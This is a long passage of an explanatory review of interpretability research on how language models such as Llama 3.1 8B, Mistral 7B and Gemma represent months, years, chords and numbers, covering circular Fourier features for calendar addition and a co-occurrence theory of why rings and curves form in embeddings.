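It is much weaker evidence that the models calculate by rotation. If a model adds six months by making half a turn, moving August to October on the circle should change its answer from February to April. The same change should happen if the model looks up October as month 10, adds 6 and converts 16 into April. Mistral's mistakes don't settle the matter either. Of its 19 wrong months, 17 were one month too early, which could come from a rotation that stops short or from a sum that is too small by one.

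Engels and colleagues only tentatively suggested a method like the clock. Their main evidence was a second ring, representing the answer, at the last token of the prompt. This ring became clear in layer 25 of Mistral after they used a regression to subtract everything that depended on the starting day alone or the number of days alone.

### Following the question to layer 18

Feucht and colleagues looked for the calculation itself in Llama 3.1 8B, an updated version of Llama 3 8B. They gave the model questions about months, weekdays and times on a 24-hour clock, with offsets of up to two full cycles, and ordinary additions such as "6+8=".

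The first experiments swapped whole activations between prompts to see where the information travels. In "six months after August", the offset "six" reaches the last token in layer 15. The month follows by about layer 17, because changing the activation at "August" has no effect after that. From layer 18 on, swapping the last token's activation makes the model give the other prompt's answer. The offset and the month therefore seem to meet at the last token in layer 18.

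Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to separate the inputs there. Suppose the question in a second prompt is which month comes two months after October. DAS adjusts a set of directions until copying only the part of the activation along them from this prompt into the August question makes the model answer "April", six months after October. With other training targets, DAS can find directions for the offset or for the answer.

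For the month problems, eight of the 4,096 dimensions were enough. Just before the MLP in layer 18, copying the starting month from one prompt to another gave the predicted answer for 93% of new pairs of prompts, and copying the offset did so for 98%. Just after the MLP, copying the starting month worked about 80 percentage points less often, while copying the answer now worked for 85% of pairs. This MLP therefore appears to combine the starting month and the offset. The results for weekdays and hours were similar.

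These scores call for caution because DAS searches for directions that produce the desired effect. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how such a direction can mislead. It may combine two components, one that varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and one that affects the output but normally hardly varies. Patching along the combined direction changes the answer through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

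The training objective can also exaggerate the effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) found that DAS with the cross-entropy objective, which Feucht and colleagues also used, often finds a part of the activation that changes the output more than the whole activation does. The paper proves that the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, to a first approximation, so one part can exceed the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. A high score therefore doesn't prove that Llama stores the month in exactly those eight dimensions. The scores are better evidence about timing, because the same search that succeeds for the starting month before the MLP mostly fails after it.

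Other models show a similar change with depth. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, gave the month questions to Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They steered the models with differences between average activations, a method that involves no such search. Changing the starting month worked mainly in the first two-thirds of the layers, and changing the answer at the last token worked mainly in the last third. This supports the general order of events but not any particular method of addition.

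If Llama rotated around the month ring, we would expect a ring for the answer at the last token as soon as the answer appears. Feucht and colleagues found the month ring throughout the layers at the word "August", but couldn't reliably find one for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25. They searched only the first five principal components, though. In Mistral, the leading components hid the answer ring until Engels and colleagues subtracted the effects of the inputs, so Feucht and colleagues could have missed a ring in layer 18 for the same reason.

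### Fourteen before February

Moving activations between calendar questions and ordinary sums gives better evidence against rotation. If Llama works out "six months after August" by adding 8 and 6, its layer 18 activations at the end of that phrase should contain much the same information as those at the end of "6+8=".

Feucht and colleagues copied the directions for the answer from "6+8=" into month questions, and Llama output "February", the month two places past December, rather than "14". This patch produced the expected month about as often as Llama outputs the correct month without any intervention. The same patch worked at least 40% of the time for weekdays and hours.

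They also did the reverse, copying the answer from the August question into an unrelated addition. Llama produced 14, and the patch never made a month more likely. This test can distinguish two methods that give the same month. Sums of 3 and 15 both mean March, so they share one point on a month ring, but the patch produced 3 from one question and 15 from the other. The table shows why the period matters, using sums up to 36, the largest sum in the month questions.

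| Period | August (8) | Six (6) | Total (14) | Sums at the same position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | all even numbers |
| 5 | 216° | 72° | 288° | 4, 9, 14, 19, 24, 29, 34 |
| 10 | 288° | 216° | 144° | 4, 14, 24, 34 |
| 20 | 144° | 108° | 252° | 14, 34 |
| 50 | 57.6° | 43.2° | 100.8° | 14 |
| 12 (month ring) | 240° | 180° | 60° | 2, 14, 26 |

Rotation around the month ring gives February directly, but it doesn't distinguish 2, 14 and 26. The circles of period 2, 5 and 10 give the last digit of the sum, but they can't distinguish 14 (February) from 4 (April). Llama therefore also needs a slower wave, or some other indication of the sum's size, to choose February.

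Patching the additions also raised the probability Llama gave to 114, sometimes above that of 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that this happens because calendar questions have small sums and never require the hundreds digit. The circles would produce the same effect, because every period from 2 to 100 in their set divides 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on all of those circles. Counting answers like 114 as matches for 14, the patch from months to addition gave the predicted sum more than 60% of the time.

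Twenty months after October is June, since 10 + 20 = 30, and subtracting two full years (24 months) leaves 6. When Llama got questions like this wrong, the patch still produced the right sum in 63% of cases, so many of the mistakes seem to happen after the addition, when Llama has to turn the sum back into a month.

The pattern of mistakes fits this explanation. Llama correctly answered all the month questions with sums up to 12, but only 68% of those with sums from 13 to 24 and 31% of those with larger sums. On a ring, passing December should be no harder than passing June. But the size of the drop depends on the test. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 77 of the 78 questions in Engels and colleagues' set that pass December. On that full set, Haim and McNamee measured 95% accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 82% for Feucht and colleagues' wording over the same range of sums. Both of the easier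 tests used only the model's scores for the twelve months.

### The neurons that add

Feucht and colleagues next tested whether Llama represents the sum with the Fourier features that earlier work had found in arithmetic. They trained probes on ordinary additions to read the sine and cosine of the sum for each period, then used the probes' directions to steer Llama's answers to calendar questions. For example, setting the circle for every period to the position for 6 should make Llama answer "June" whatever the question was.

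On average, steering worked, but only when the researchers made the waves ten times their natural size. Results also varied by question: steering mostly worked for "Seven months after January" and mostly failed for "Three months after January". *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the study, calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" because of this magnification. The experiment shows that directions learned from sums can control calendar answers, but at their natural size these waves may not determine the answer alone.

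The researchers then searched the MLP in layer 18 for neurons whose output lies largely within the answer directions for addition. They found 28, about 0.2% of the MLP's neurons. Repeating the search found 16 neurons for months and 15 for weekdays, all among the same 28. The neurons fall into separate groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. One neuron with period 10, for example, responds the same way to 06:00 and 16:00 and has a matching pattern for June.

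Each neuron calculates two weighted sums of its input, passes one through a smooth threshold function, and multiplies the results. In the questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons take one factor mainly from the starting time and the other mainly from the offset. In one neuron of period 5, the first factor is active when the hour is a multiple of five, and the second when the offset leaves a remainder of 1 after division by five. Their product responds to combinations such as six hours after 15:00, where the total, 21, also leaves a remainder of 1. Other neurons in the group cover other combinations, and the group's outputs add up to a vector that points to the right position on the circle of period 5. The clock method needs this kind of multiplication, which Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't locate in GPT-J.

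To test whether the model needs these 28 neurons, Feucht and colleagues switched them off, reversed their sign, or switched off all the other neurons in the same MLP. The table gives accuracy for offsets within one cycle.

| Task | No change | Only the 28 left on | The 28 switched off | The 28 reversed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 20% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 15% | 8% |
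| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 16% | 4% |
| Addition | 95% | 86% | 24% | 3% | 0.5% |

On problems about months, switching off the 28 neurons lowers accuracy by 44 percentage points, while switching off the other 99.8% of the MLP lowers it by three. This also answers much of the worry that the DAS directions only opened a pathway that Llama doesn't normally use. If they had, switching off the neurons that write to them should have lowered accuracy only slightly. But accuracy without the 28 neurons is still well above chance, so other parts of the model must contribute to the answer.

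A smaller intervention confirms that the fast circles help to separate neighbouring numbers. Switching off only the two neurons with period 2 moved probability from the correct month to its neighbours, whose numbers have the opposite parity.

### Between the two rings

The two sets of experiments are compatible because they concern different stages of the calculation. Engels and colleagues changed the ring at the word "August", in the early layers. Feucht and colleagues found the sum at the last token in layer 18. In Llama 3.1 8B, the early ring records that the question is about August, the MLP in layer 18 helps compute 14, and a ring for the answer becomes visible several layers later. Wurgaft and colleagues steered along this later ring, in layer 28, and moved the answer smoothly from month to month. They acknowledge that they controlled only the output, not the intermediate steps, so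 their results fit either way of adding.

The order of events may also explain why Haim and McNamee could change the answer only in late layers. They built their steering vector for "February" from the average activation of all questions that the model answered with "February". In layer 18, this average would mix sums of 2 and 14, which have different positions on most of the number circles. Averaging makes more sense after the model has converted the sums into months, because 2 and 14 both become February.

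It remains unclear how Llama gets from August to 8. No weighted sum of a month's two coordinates on the ring can alternate between odd and even months, so the component of period 2 can't come directly from the ring. Either the MLPs in earlier layers convert the ring position into a number, or Llama stores the month's number separately in other directions. The interventions by Engels and colleagues favour conversion, at least in Mistral and Llama 3 8B, because the models' answers changed as predicted after the researchers averaged out everything except the ring. Feucht and colleagues also leave open how Llama turns 14 back into February.

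The weekday numbering is harder to explain. Sums copied from weekday questions came out four too high, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1, but steering with the Fourier probes worked best with Saturday as 0. For sums from 10 to 16, the two numberings agree on the last digit, which runs from 0 for Saturday to 6 for Friday, but they disagree elsewhere. Feucht and colleagues suggest that weekdays, unlike months, have no standard numbering in text. They are confident that Llama uses the addition neurons for weekdays but don't claim to know how it numbers the days.

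The evidence for base-10 calendar arithmetic comes from one model and from questions about counting forwards. Feucht and colleagues did not test "four months before July" or ask how far apart two months are. *Successor Heads* (2023) provides an earlier hint from Pythia 1.4B. It studied an attention head that moves from one item in a series to the next, such as from Monday to Tuesday. The head's input contained features for numbers modulo 10, and steering with them worked across different series. But moving forward by one is much simpler than adding six, so this doesn't confirm the same mechanism.

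We therefore learn little about how models calculate by comparing their rings. GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B both have a month ring, but GPT-2 can't answer the questions, and Llama appears to do the addition on circles unrelated to the calendar.

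## Why do these shapes appear?

Karkada and colleagues argue that the month ring reflects how often the names of the months appear near one another in text. They prove this for word embeddings, which have one fixed vector per word, and then check whether a language model has the shapes that the proof predicts. The ring's usefulness for calendar arithmetic would be a more complicated explanation, and it doesn't fit GPT-2, which has the ring but can't count forward from August.

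### Counting words that appear together

Two words co-occur when they appear within a few words of each other. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i, and let Pᵢⱼ be the share of all nearby word pairs that consist of i and j. If the two words had nothing to do with each other, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. The ratio R = Pᵢⱼ / (PᵢPⱼ) is therefore how many times more often the pair appears than chance would produce. Its logarithm is the pointwise mutual information (PMI):

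PMI(i, j) = log(Pᵢⱼ / (PᵢPⱼ)).

PMI is 0 for a pair of unrelated words, 0.69 for a pair that appears together twice as often as chance, and negative for one that appears together less often than chance. For words that never appear together it is minus infinity, which is awkward in calculations. Karkada and colleagues therefore use M = 2(R − 1)/(R + 1), which lies between −2 and 2 and is close to the PMI when R is near 1. For R = 2, M is 0.67.

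They counted pairs of words up to 16 words apart in 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia, giving closer pairs more weight. This produces a table with a row and a column for each of the 25,000 most common words. In the 12-by-12 block for the months, January and February co-occur about as strongly as November and December, and the same goes for any other two months that are one step apart. An entry depends on the interval between the months but not on their place in the year. This is called translation symmetry, because shifting every month by the same amount leaves the block unchanged.

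Karkada and colleagues found that the entries fall off roughly exponentially as the interval grows. Storan, Tolias and Miolane checked the symmetry on a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026). They predicted the value for each pair of months from the average for its interval and got an R² of 0.87, so the symmetry is approximate but strong.

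### From counts to coordinates

Word2vec, a word-embedding method from 2013, trains on text by moving the vectors of co-occurring words closer together and pushing those of other words apart. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, an earlier paper by Karkada and others, solves a close approximation of this training process using only the statistics of the text and the training settings. Training tries to make the dot product of any two word vectors equal to the pair's entry in the table M. An embedding with 1,000 dimensions can't exactly match a table for 25,000 words, so the learned vectors depend on which parts of the table the embedding keeps.

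It keeps the leading eigenvectors. An eigenvector of M is a list of numbers v, one per word, that satisfies

Mv = λv.

Multiplying by M replaces each word's number with a weighted sum of all the words' numbers, with the largest weights on the words that co-occur with it most. An eigenvector is a pattern that survives this mixing and is only stretched by a factor λ, its eigenvalue. The whole table is a sum of such patterns:

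Mᵢⱼ = λ₁v₁(i)v₁(j) + λ₂v₂(i)v₂(j) + …

If word i has the coordinates √λ₁·v₁(i), √λ₂·v₂(i) and so on, the dot products between words reproduce the table. Classical multi-dimensional scaling constructs its ideal figures the same way. If only some of the terms fit, keeping those with the largest eigenvalues gives the closest approximation to the table. The model also learns the terms one group at a time during training.

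This proof works only if no eigenvalue is negative. The Wikipedia table has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, so Karkada and colleagues extended the proof to cover both. Their simpler formulas usually get a figure's overall size wrong, but they get the relative sizes of its parts right.

### Why a cycle gives a ring

Under translation symmetry, each row of the months' table is the row above it shifted by one place, with the last entry moving to the front. Such a table is circulant, and its eigenvectors are always waves. To see why, give each month the number cos θ, where θ is 30° times its position in the year. Mixing in the two neighbouring months with equal weight c adds

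c·cos(θ + 30°) + c·cos(θ − 30°) = 2c·cos 30° · cos θ.

The result is the same wave with a different height. This also holds for months further apart, for the sine, and for any wave that fits a whole number of times into the year.

A sine and a cosine of the same period have the same eigenvalue, so together they place the months around a circle. The slowest pair, which completes one cycle per year, has the largest eigenvalue when co-occurrence falls off smoothly with the time between months. This is because the months that co-occur most have similar values in a slow wave, which add up when mixed, while their values in a fast wave differ and partly cancel. The first two principal components therefore show a ring, and the faster waves add ripples in further dimensions.

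The four seasons are a small enough case to calculate by hand. Suppose each season has the value 1 with itself, 0.5 with the seasons next to it and 0.2 with the opposite one, so the row for spring is 1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.5. There are four eigenvectors:

- The constant pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) has eigenvalue 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 2.2.
- The patterns (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1) both have eigenvalue 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.
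- The alternating pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) has eigenvalue 1 − 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.2.

PCA subtracts the average, which removes the constant pattern because that pattern moves all four seasons equally. Scaling each remaining pattern to length 1 and multiplying it by √λ gives the coordinates.

| Season | Ring, first axis | Ring, second axis | Saddle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 0.63 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Summer | 0 | 0.63 | −0.22 |
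| Autumn | −0.63 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Winter | 0 | −0.63 | −0.22 |

The seasons form a square in calendar order when seen from above. Two opposite corners are higher than the other two, so the figure is a shallow saddle, like a Pringles crisp.

The month ring bends in the same way because of the wave that completes two cycles a year. If co-occurrence falls off exponentially, this wave is at least about half as large as the main ring. Modell and colleagues confirmed that the weekday and month rings in Mistral 7B bend through a third dimension, which the earlier two-dimensional plots could not show.

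The same calculation also produces clusters. If every pair of different seasons had the value 0.2, the three eigenvalues after the constant one would all be 0.8, and the seasons would form a regular tetrahedron, the simplex of an unordered category. Raising the value for neighbouring seasons to 0.5 flattens the tetrahedron in one direction and leaves a ring. By this account, a ring is a simplex flattened by the order of the text, which fits the finding that the weekdays form seven separate clusters in circular order.

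### Why years give an open curve

Years don't wrap around, so the first year in a list has a neighbour on only one side, and the table is no longer circulant. Karkada and colleagues solved this case for exponential decay. The eigenvectors are still waves, but they no longer fit a whole number of times into the range.

Four successive decades might have the values 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 for pairs zero, one, two and three steps apart. Once the average is subtracted, the largest eigenvalue is 1.06, and the decades' positions on that component are 0.64, 0.34, −0.34 and −0.64. On the next component, with eigenvalue 0.6, their positions are 0.39, −0.39, −0.39 and 0.39. The decades therefore run in order along the first axis while they fall and rise again along the second, which makes an arch with its ends apart. A third component, with eigenvalue 0.34, adds a ripple.

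A linear probe can recover the date from this curve, even though no single component equals the date, because a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line. In the example, the first component alone predicts a decade's position with an R² of 0.97, and adding the third makes the prediction exact.

Karkada and colleagues prove an upper limit on the probe's error for repeating sequences. For a one-dimensional sequence, the limit on the squared error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/r, where r is the number of components the probe can use. They tested this on Wikipedia embeddings for the years 1900 to 2020, training each probe on 60 randomly chosen years. The training error fell as predicted, even though years don't repeat. With as many components as training years, the probe fitted those years perfectly but did badly on the others. Penalizing large weights fixed this. We would therefore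 expect a linear probe for years to succeed even if the timeline is curved and rippled, so its success isn't evidence that the timeline is straight.

### Analogies and family trees

Other patterns of co-occurrence produce other shapes. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) considers words that differ in several yes-or-no attributes, such as gender or number, each of which affects which words appear together. The resulting embeddings form parallelograms, which is why "king − man + woman = queen" works. But the analogies are nearly perfect only if each attribute has a weak effect, the effects are about equally strong, and the embedding has few dimensions. These conditions may partly explain why analogies often fail in practice.

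Karkada and colleagues say their theory does not explain hierarchies. Two of them, Nava and Wyart, have since filled much of this gap. They found that how often two words co-occur falls approximately exponentially with the distance between them in WordNet's tree of concepts. In an ideal tree, swapping two sibling branches leaves the co-occurrence table unchanged, just as shifting the months does.

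Suppose "bird" has the value 0.5 with "fish" and 0.2 with both "flower" and "tree", and the other words' values are set the same way. Apart from the constant pattern, the pattern with the largest eigenvalue, 1.1, separates animals from plants. The patterns that separate bird from fish and flower from tree each have eigenvalue 0.5. Nava and Wyart prove that this order, from broad divisions to fine ones, holds for trees of any depth if co-occurrence is positive and always decreases with distance.

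| Four items | Values for the first item | Eigenvalues without the average | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasons | 1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 | ring with a shallow saddle |
| Decades | 1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.06, 0.6, 0.34 | open arch |
| Bird, fish, flower, tree | 1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.1, 0.5, 0.5 | two pairs, far apart |
| Unordered category | 1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | tetrahedron |

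Nava and Wyart report the predicted order in word2vec embeddings for many small trees from WordNet, and in Gemma's unembeddings. Park and colleagues had derived the right angles between general and specific concepts from how a concept vector should behave. Nava and Wyart argue that approximate right angles can arise from the word counts alone, without any mechanism for hierarchies in the model.

### Comparing the predictions with real models

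To test the theory, Karkada and colleagues estimated the rate of exponential decay from the Wikipedia counts and used their formulas to draw the months and the years from 1700 to 2020. Both drawings closely resemble the Wikipedia embeddings and the activations of Gemma 2 2B. The theory also predicts that plotting any two components against each other gives a Lissajous curve, the looping figure that two sine waves trace on an oscilloscope. These curves appear in the Wikipedia embeddings for the years and all 365 calendar dates.

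Most departures from the prediction have clear causes. The timeline from Wikipedia has kinks at the two world wars because so many articles discuss them that those years don't fit the pattern of the others. Gemma processes a year digit by digit, so it also gives 1735, 1835 and 1935 similar activations.

The same argument applies to maps, in two dimensions. If the co-occurrence of two US states depends only on the distance between them, the leading components should vary slowly across the country. Karkada and colleagues found this pattern in Wikipedia embeddings, in Gemma and in EmbeddingGemma, a model that turns whole sentences into vectors. But they chose the prediction's two parameters by eye, and left out Gemma's strongest component because it distinguished states with two-token names, such as New York.

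The comparison with Gemma relies largely on how the plots look. Almost any smooth decline in co-occurrence puts the slowest waves first and so predicts a ring, which makes the match weak evidence for the exact form of the decline. For word embeddings, Storan and colleagues measured a typical step of 31° between neighbouring months in their Wikipedia sample, compared with 30° in a perfect ring. Over the first four components, the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual months averaged 0.96, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the month names.

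### A ring without any pairs of months

If the ring comes from how often months appear together, deleting those pairs should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues set all 144 entries in the months' block to zero, as if the months co-occurred only by chance, and calculated new 1,000-dimensional embeddings from the altered table. The months still formed a ring in the right order. The dot products between them even came close to the original values that the researchers had deleted. (They left "May" out when finding the plane of the ring, because the word is also a verb.)

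The rest of the table still contained the information. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", while "beach" and "hurricane" appear more often with "August". January and February therefore appear with similar words even if they never appear together, and an embedding with a limited number of dimensions has to use that similarity.

Karkada and colleagues turn this into a model with a hidden variable, the time of year t. Each word i has a favourite time tᵢ, and its probability rises and falls around it:

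P(i | t) = P(i)·(1 + g(t − tᵢ)),

where g is highest at zero and averages zero over the year. If words depend on each other only through the season, averaging over the year gives

Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ·(1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)),

where the function K depends only on the gap between the two favourite times. Translation symmetry, which the researchers had previously assumed, now follows from the model. The model also explains why the ring is so robust. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow with the number of seasonal words, so changing 144 entries hardly affects them when there are thousands of such words. This protection requires an embedding with far fewer dimensions than words. With no limit on its size, an embedding could reproduce the deleted entries as well.

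Karkada and colleagues then reduced the table to the twelve months and ten highly seasonal words, again without any month–month pairs, and the ring reappeared. When the number words from "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words, the months were out of order. With helper words drawn from the 100 most seasonal words, the error fell in proportion to one over the square root of the number of helpers, and faster than with random words. However, the researchers had identified seasonal words by their similarity to the months' embeddings, so the selection method partly explains why the best helpers worked.

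These experiments alter a table of counts. The researchers did not retrain a language model on text without pairs of months, so for language models the evidence is still only that the shapes match. However, they cite other studies in which language models learned word-pair statistics before more complex patterns, which would give pair counts an early influence on a model's representations.

### The ring as a form of compression

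*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different kind of network, an autoencoder. The network received a list showing which of 10,000 common words occurred in a Wikipedia passage. It had to compress the list into a much smaller set of numbers and then rebuild it. With 1,000 numbers, the months formed a ring. With 200, words also gathered into clusters such as sports, verbs and names.

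In superposition, features that share dimensions interfere with one another, and researchers usually treat this interference as noise that the network has to remove. Prieto and colleagues show that it can help when words tend to appear together. If a passage contains "December", the overlap between the two words' directions helps the network rebuild "Christmas". If a passage mentions all twelve months, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancel. The network relies almost entirely on such overlap to rebuild the names of the Beatles. It could hardly rebuild "Beatles" from that word alone, but it did much better when related words were present.

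The ring appears only when the network has few dimensions relative to the number of features. In a test with twelve artificial features correlated in a cycle, the network arranged them in a ring when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten, it placed them in opposite pairs, and with twelve, it gave each feature its own direction. In the text experiment, the ring of months also faded as the network grew, sooner than the ordered arrangement of the Roman numerals from I to X. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights common in language-model training, favours the compressed arrangement and restored the word clusters in a network where they had weakened.

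This seems to conflict with the theory of Karkada and colleagues, in which the ring remains however many dimensions there are. The results differ because the networks have to reproduce different things. Word2vec's dot products have to match the co-occurrence table, which contains the cycle. The autoencoder has to reproduce the list of words, and with enough dimensions it can do so perfectly by keeping every word separate. A language model does neither exactly. Llama 3.1 8B still has a month ring with 4,096 dimensions, but it has to fit so many other features into them that we can't tell from its ring which account describes it better.

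### Shapes that come from a task

Some rings can't come from co-occurrence. Networks that learn only modular addition arrange numbers in circles even though every pair of numbers appears together equally often. Prieto and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two kinds of feature. A *presence-coding* feature records whether something is there, such as the word "January", and related features form a shape only if they are correlated and the network has too few dimensions to represent them separately. A *value-coding* feature records a quantity the network needs for its task, such as a coordinate or the sine of an angle, and plotting several of these together reveals a circle or a map.

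To test this, they trained a network to predict the direction of one US city from another, such as north-west, using 1,000 cities. Each pair appeared only once, so the cities weren't correlated. The network still learned a map. A linear probe trained on some of the cities predicted the coordinates of the others with an R² of 0.98. When the researchers averaged out everything except the coordinates, the network's accuracy fell only from 98% to 93%, but when they removed the coordinates, it fell to 22%. A network for modular addition gave similar results, with 94% accuracy using only its sines and cosines and 3% without them.

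Prieto and colleagues suggest tracing a shape's origin by checking whether it matches the co-occurrence statistics of the text. For the months, a match doesn't settle whether the ring came from those statistics or formed because it helps with calendar questions, since the months co-occur in a cycle and a ring would match either way. GPT-2 is evidence for the statistics, because it has the ring but can't answer calendar questions. In Llama, training could have sharpened a ring that the statistics first produced.

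### From rings to chords and stars

Storan and colleagues extended the theory from shifts to other groups of symmetries, which are rearrangements that leave the co-occurrence table unchanged. They prove that the coordinates of the embeddings come from the group's irreducible representations, the basic patterns into which the group's effects can be broken down. For the twelve shifts of the calendar, these patterns are sine and cosine waves.

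Musical chords have a richer symmetry group. Transposing a chord moves all its notes up by the same amount, and inverting it, in the sense used here, mirrors its notes, which turns a major chord into a minor one. Together these operations can turn any of the 24 major and minor chords into any other. Storan and colleagues tabulated how often chords appear close together in 371 chorales by Bach. If the symmetry is assumed, the table needs only 19 separate numbers instead of 300, and these still account for most of its variation (R² = 0.82). None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords fit nearly as well.

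The theory then predicts a circle of major chords and a circle of minor chords in the same plane, with the two sets interleaved. In the leading plane of the embeddings, the chords formed the circle of fifths, which musicians use to show which keys are closely related. The average cosine similarity between the predicted and actual chord vectors was 0.98. It was 0.91 in ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences, but that prediction used the model's own activations instead of chord counts.

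They also tested the theory on stars. Other researchers had found that the activations of large language models for 188 stars and constellations lie on a sphere when the prompt asks about closeness in the sky. If similarity depends only on the angle between two stars, the theory predicts a sphere plus finer patterns called spherical harmonics, the equivalent of faster waves on a ring. Five of the seven models had these patterns in the predicted order. In Mistral Large 2 (123 billion parameters), the average cosine similarity with the true positions was 0.92, compared with 0.12 for shuffled stars.

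The link to text is weaker here. Storan and colleagues searched 24 astronomy books and found four, all observing guides, in which co-occurrence was related to position in the sky. Embeddings from these guides, which total 131,000 tokens, had a similarity of 0.55 with the true positions, compared with 0.22 for shuffled stars. The Wikipedia sample was 130 times as large but showed no such relationship, because most of its uses of the words had nothing to do with the sky. The researchers estimate that a sphere as clear as Mistral's would require 32 to 64 times as much text as the guides contain. That is plausible, but Mistral could also have learned the positions from catalogues that list coordinates. Either way, its sphere comes from writing about the sky, which matters when using a shared shape as evidence about the Platonic representation hypothesis.

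### Distances along the curve

Modell and colleagues start from the concept instead of the text. They treat a feature as a set of values with a distance between each pair, such as the number of days between two dates, going the shorter way around the year. They assume that for nearby values, the cosine similarity of the representations falls smoothly as the squared distance between the values grows. They then prove that distance along the curve formed by the representations is proportional to the distance between the values, even where straight-line distance would be misleading.

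In embeddings of calendar dates from an OpenAI model, the two kinds of distance matched well (r = 0.97). Colours followed the colour wheel, but the match was looser. In GPT-2 small, the years of the twentieth century were in almost perfect order, but later years were further apart than earlier ones. Modell and colleagues got a very good match (r = 0.99) when they measured distance by the logarithm of 2019 minus the year, because GPT-2 was released in 2019. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. They chose the scale after evenly spaced years had failed to match, so it needs to be tested on models released in other years.

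Translation symmetry also fails for these years because they are unevenly spaced. Under that symmetry, every one-year step would have the same length. The exponential decay in Karkada and colleagues' theory doesn't quite fit the assumption about cosine similarity either. For nearby points, quadrupling the interval only about doubles the distance, because the fastest waves make the full curve extremely jagged. Keeping only the slower waves smooths the curve. This fits the results of Modell and colleagues, who usually had to project representations onto a few dimensions before the distances matched.

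Modell and colleagues suggest that these curves bend because the bends are useful to later layers. Karkada and colleagues argue that the bends are the faster waves in the co-occurrence table and would appear even if no later layer used them. Word embeddings also have the bends, even though they have no later layers, so usefulness to later layers can't be the only cause.

### What one vector per word leaves out

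The proofs concern embeddings, but a language model adjusts its activations to the context. When Gemma's prompt is only the word "May", the month is out of place on the ring in every layer. When the prompt is "The month of the year is May", the ring becomes rounder from layer to layer as the model uses the context to rule out the verb "may". Context can also replace one shape with another. In Llama, dates that had formed a ring formed four clusters instead when the questions were about the seasons. Karkada and colleagues have no theory for such changes.

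Counts of word pairs also can't directly explain a curve for a quantity that has no words of its own. Claude 3.5 Haiku has to calculate the number of characters in a line, which makes that number a value-coding feature in Prieto and colleagues' terms, but its curve still has ripples like those in the curve for historical years.

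## Do different models learn the same number representations?

If co-occurrence in text produces these shapes, models trained on similar text should end up with similar ones. Numbers are a convenient test because some models have a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so researchers can compare their embeddings number by number without choosing prompts or layers. This doesn't work for models that split numbers into single digits. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), PaLM, Qwen and the early Llama models do this, while Llama 3 and OpenAI's recent open models have a token for every number of up to three digits.

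Two models could represent numbers "the same way" in several senses. They might use waves with the same periods, have similar representations for the same pairs of numbers, or both make a number's last digit easy to read. Two models can match in one of these ways without matching in the others.

### Eight models and 63 frequencies

Štefánik and colleagues make the strongest case that number representations are nearly universal. They compared embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999 in eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families.

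Each model has its own coordinates, so comparing embeddings directly across models would be meaningless. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) instead compares the similarities between embeddings. For each model, the researchers calculated the cosine similarity of every pair of numbers, which gives 499,500 values. They then calculated the rank correlation between two models' values. A correlation of 1 means both models rank all the pairs in the same order. Rotating one model's embeddings, or rescaling them all by the same factor, doesn't change the correlation.

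As a baseline, Štefánik and colleagues repeated the analysis with 1,000 random word pieces from the vocabulary shared by all the models. Every pair of models had more similar representations of numbers than of word pieces. The similarity scores were high even between model families, although the Phi models matched the others less well.

The researchers also compared the waves in the embeddings. They applied PCA and measured the strength of each frequency in each component across the numbers 0 to 999. There are 500 possible frequencies, from one cycle over the whole range to one cycle every two numbers. For each pair of models, they listed the 63 strongest frequencies in each and divided the number of frequencies on both lists by the number on at least one. The result was 1 for every pair, so all eight models had the same 63 strongest frequencies. Two lists of 63 chosen at random would share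 about eight. The random word pieces showed no such agreement.

Štefánik and colleagues picked 63 because it was the largest number of frequencies that gave perfect agreement, so the perfect score partly reflects that choice. It is still far above chance. With more than about 250 frequencies, the models agreed more on random word pieces than on numbers, but lists that long were mostly noise.

The Phi models share all 63 frequencies with the other models but have lower RSA scores. This is possible because the list of frequencies doesn't include the strength of each wave. Suppose two models each represent numbers with a circle of period 10 and a circle of period 100. In one model, the period-10 circle accounts for 90% of each embedding's squared length, and in the other it accounts for 10%. In the first model, 37 is closer to 47 (cosine similarity 0.98) than to 38 (0.83). In the second, these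 values are reversed, so 37 is closer to 38.

### Reading a number from its waves

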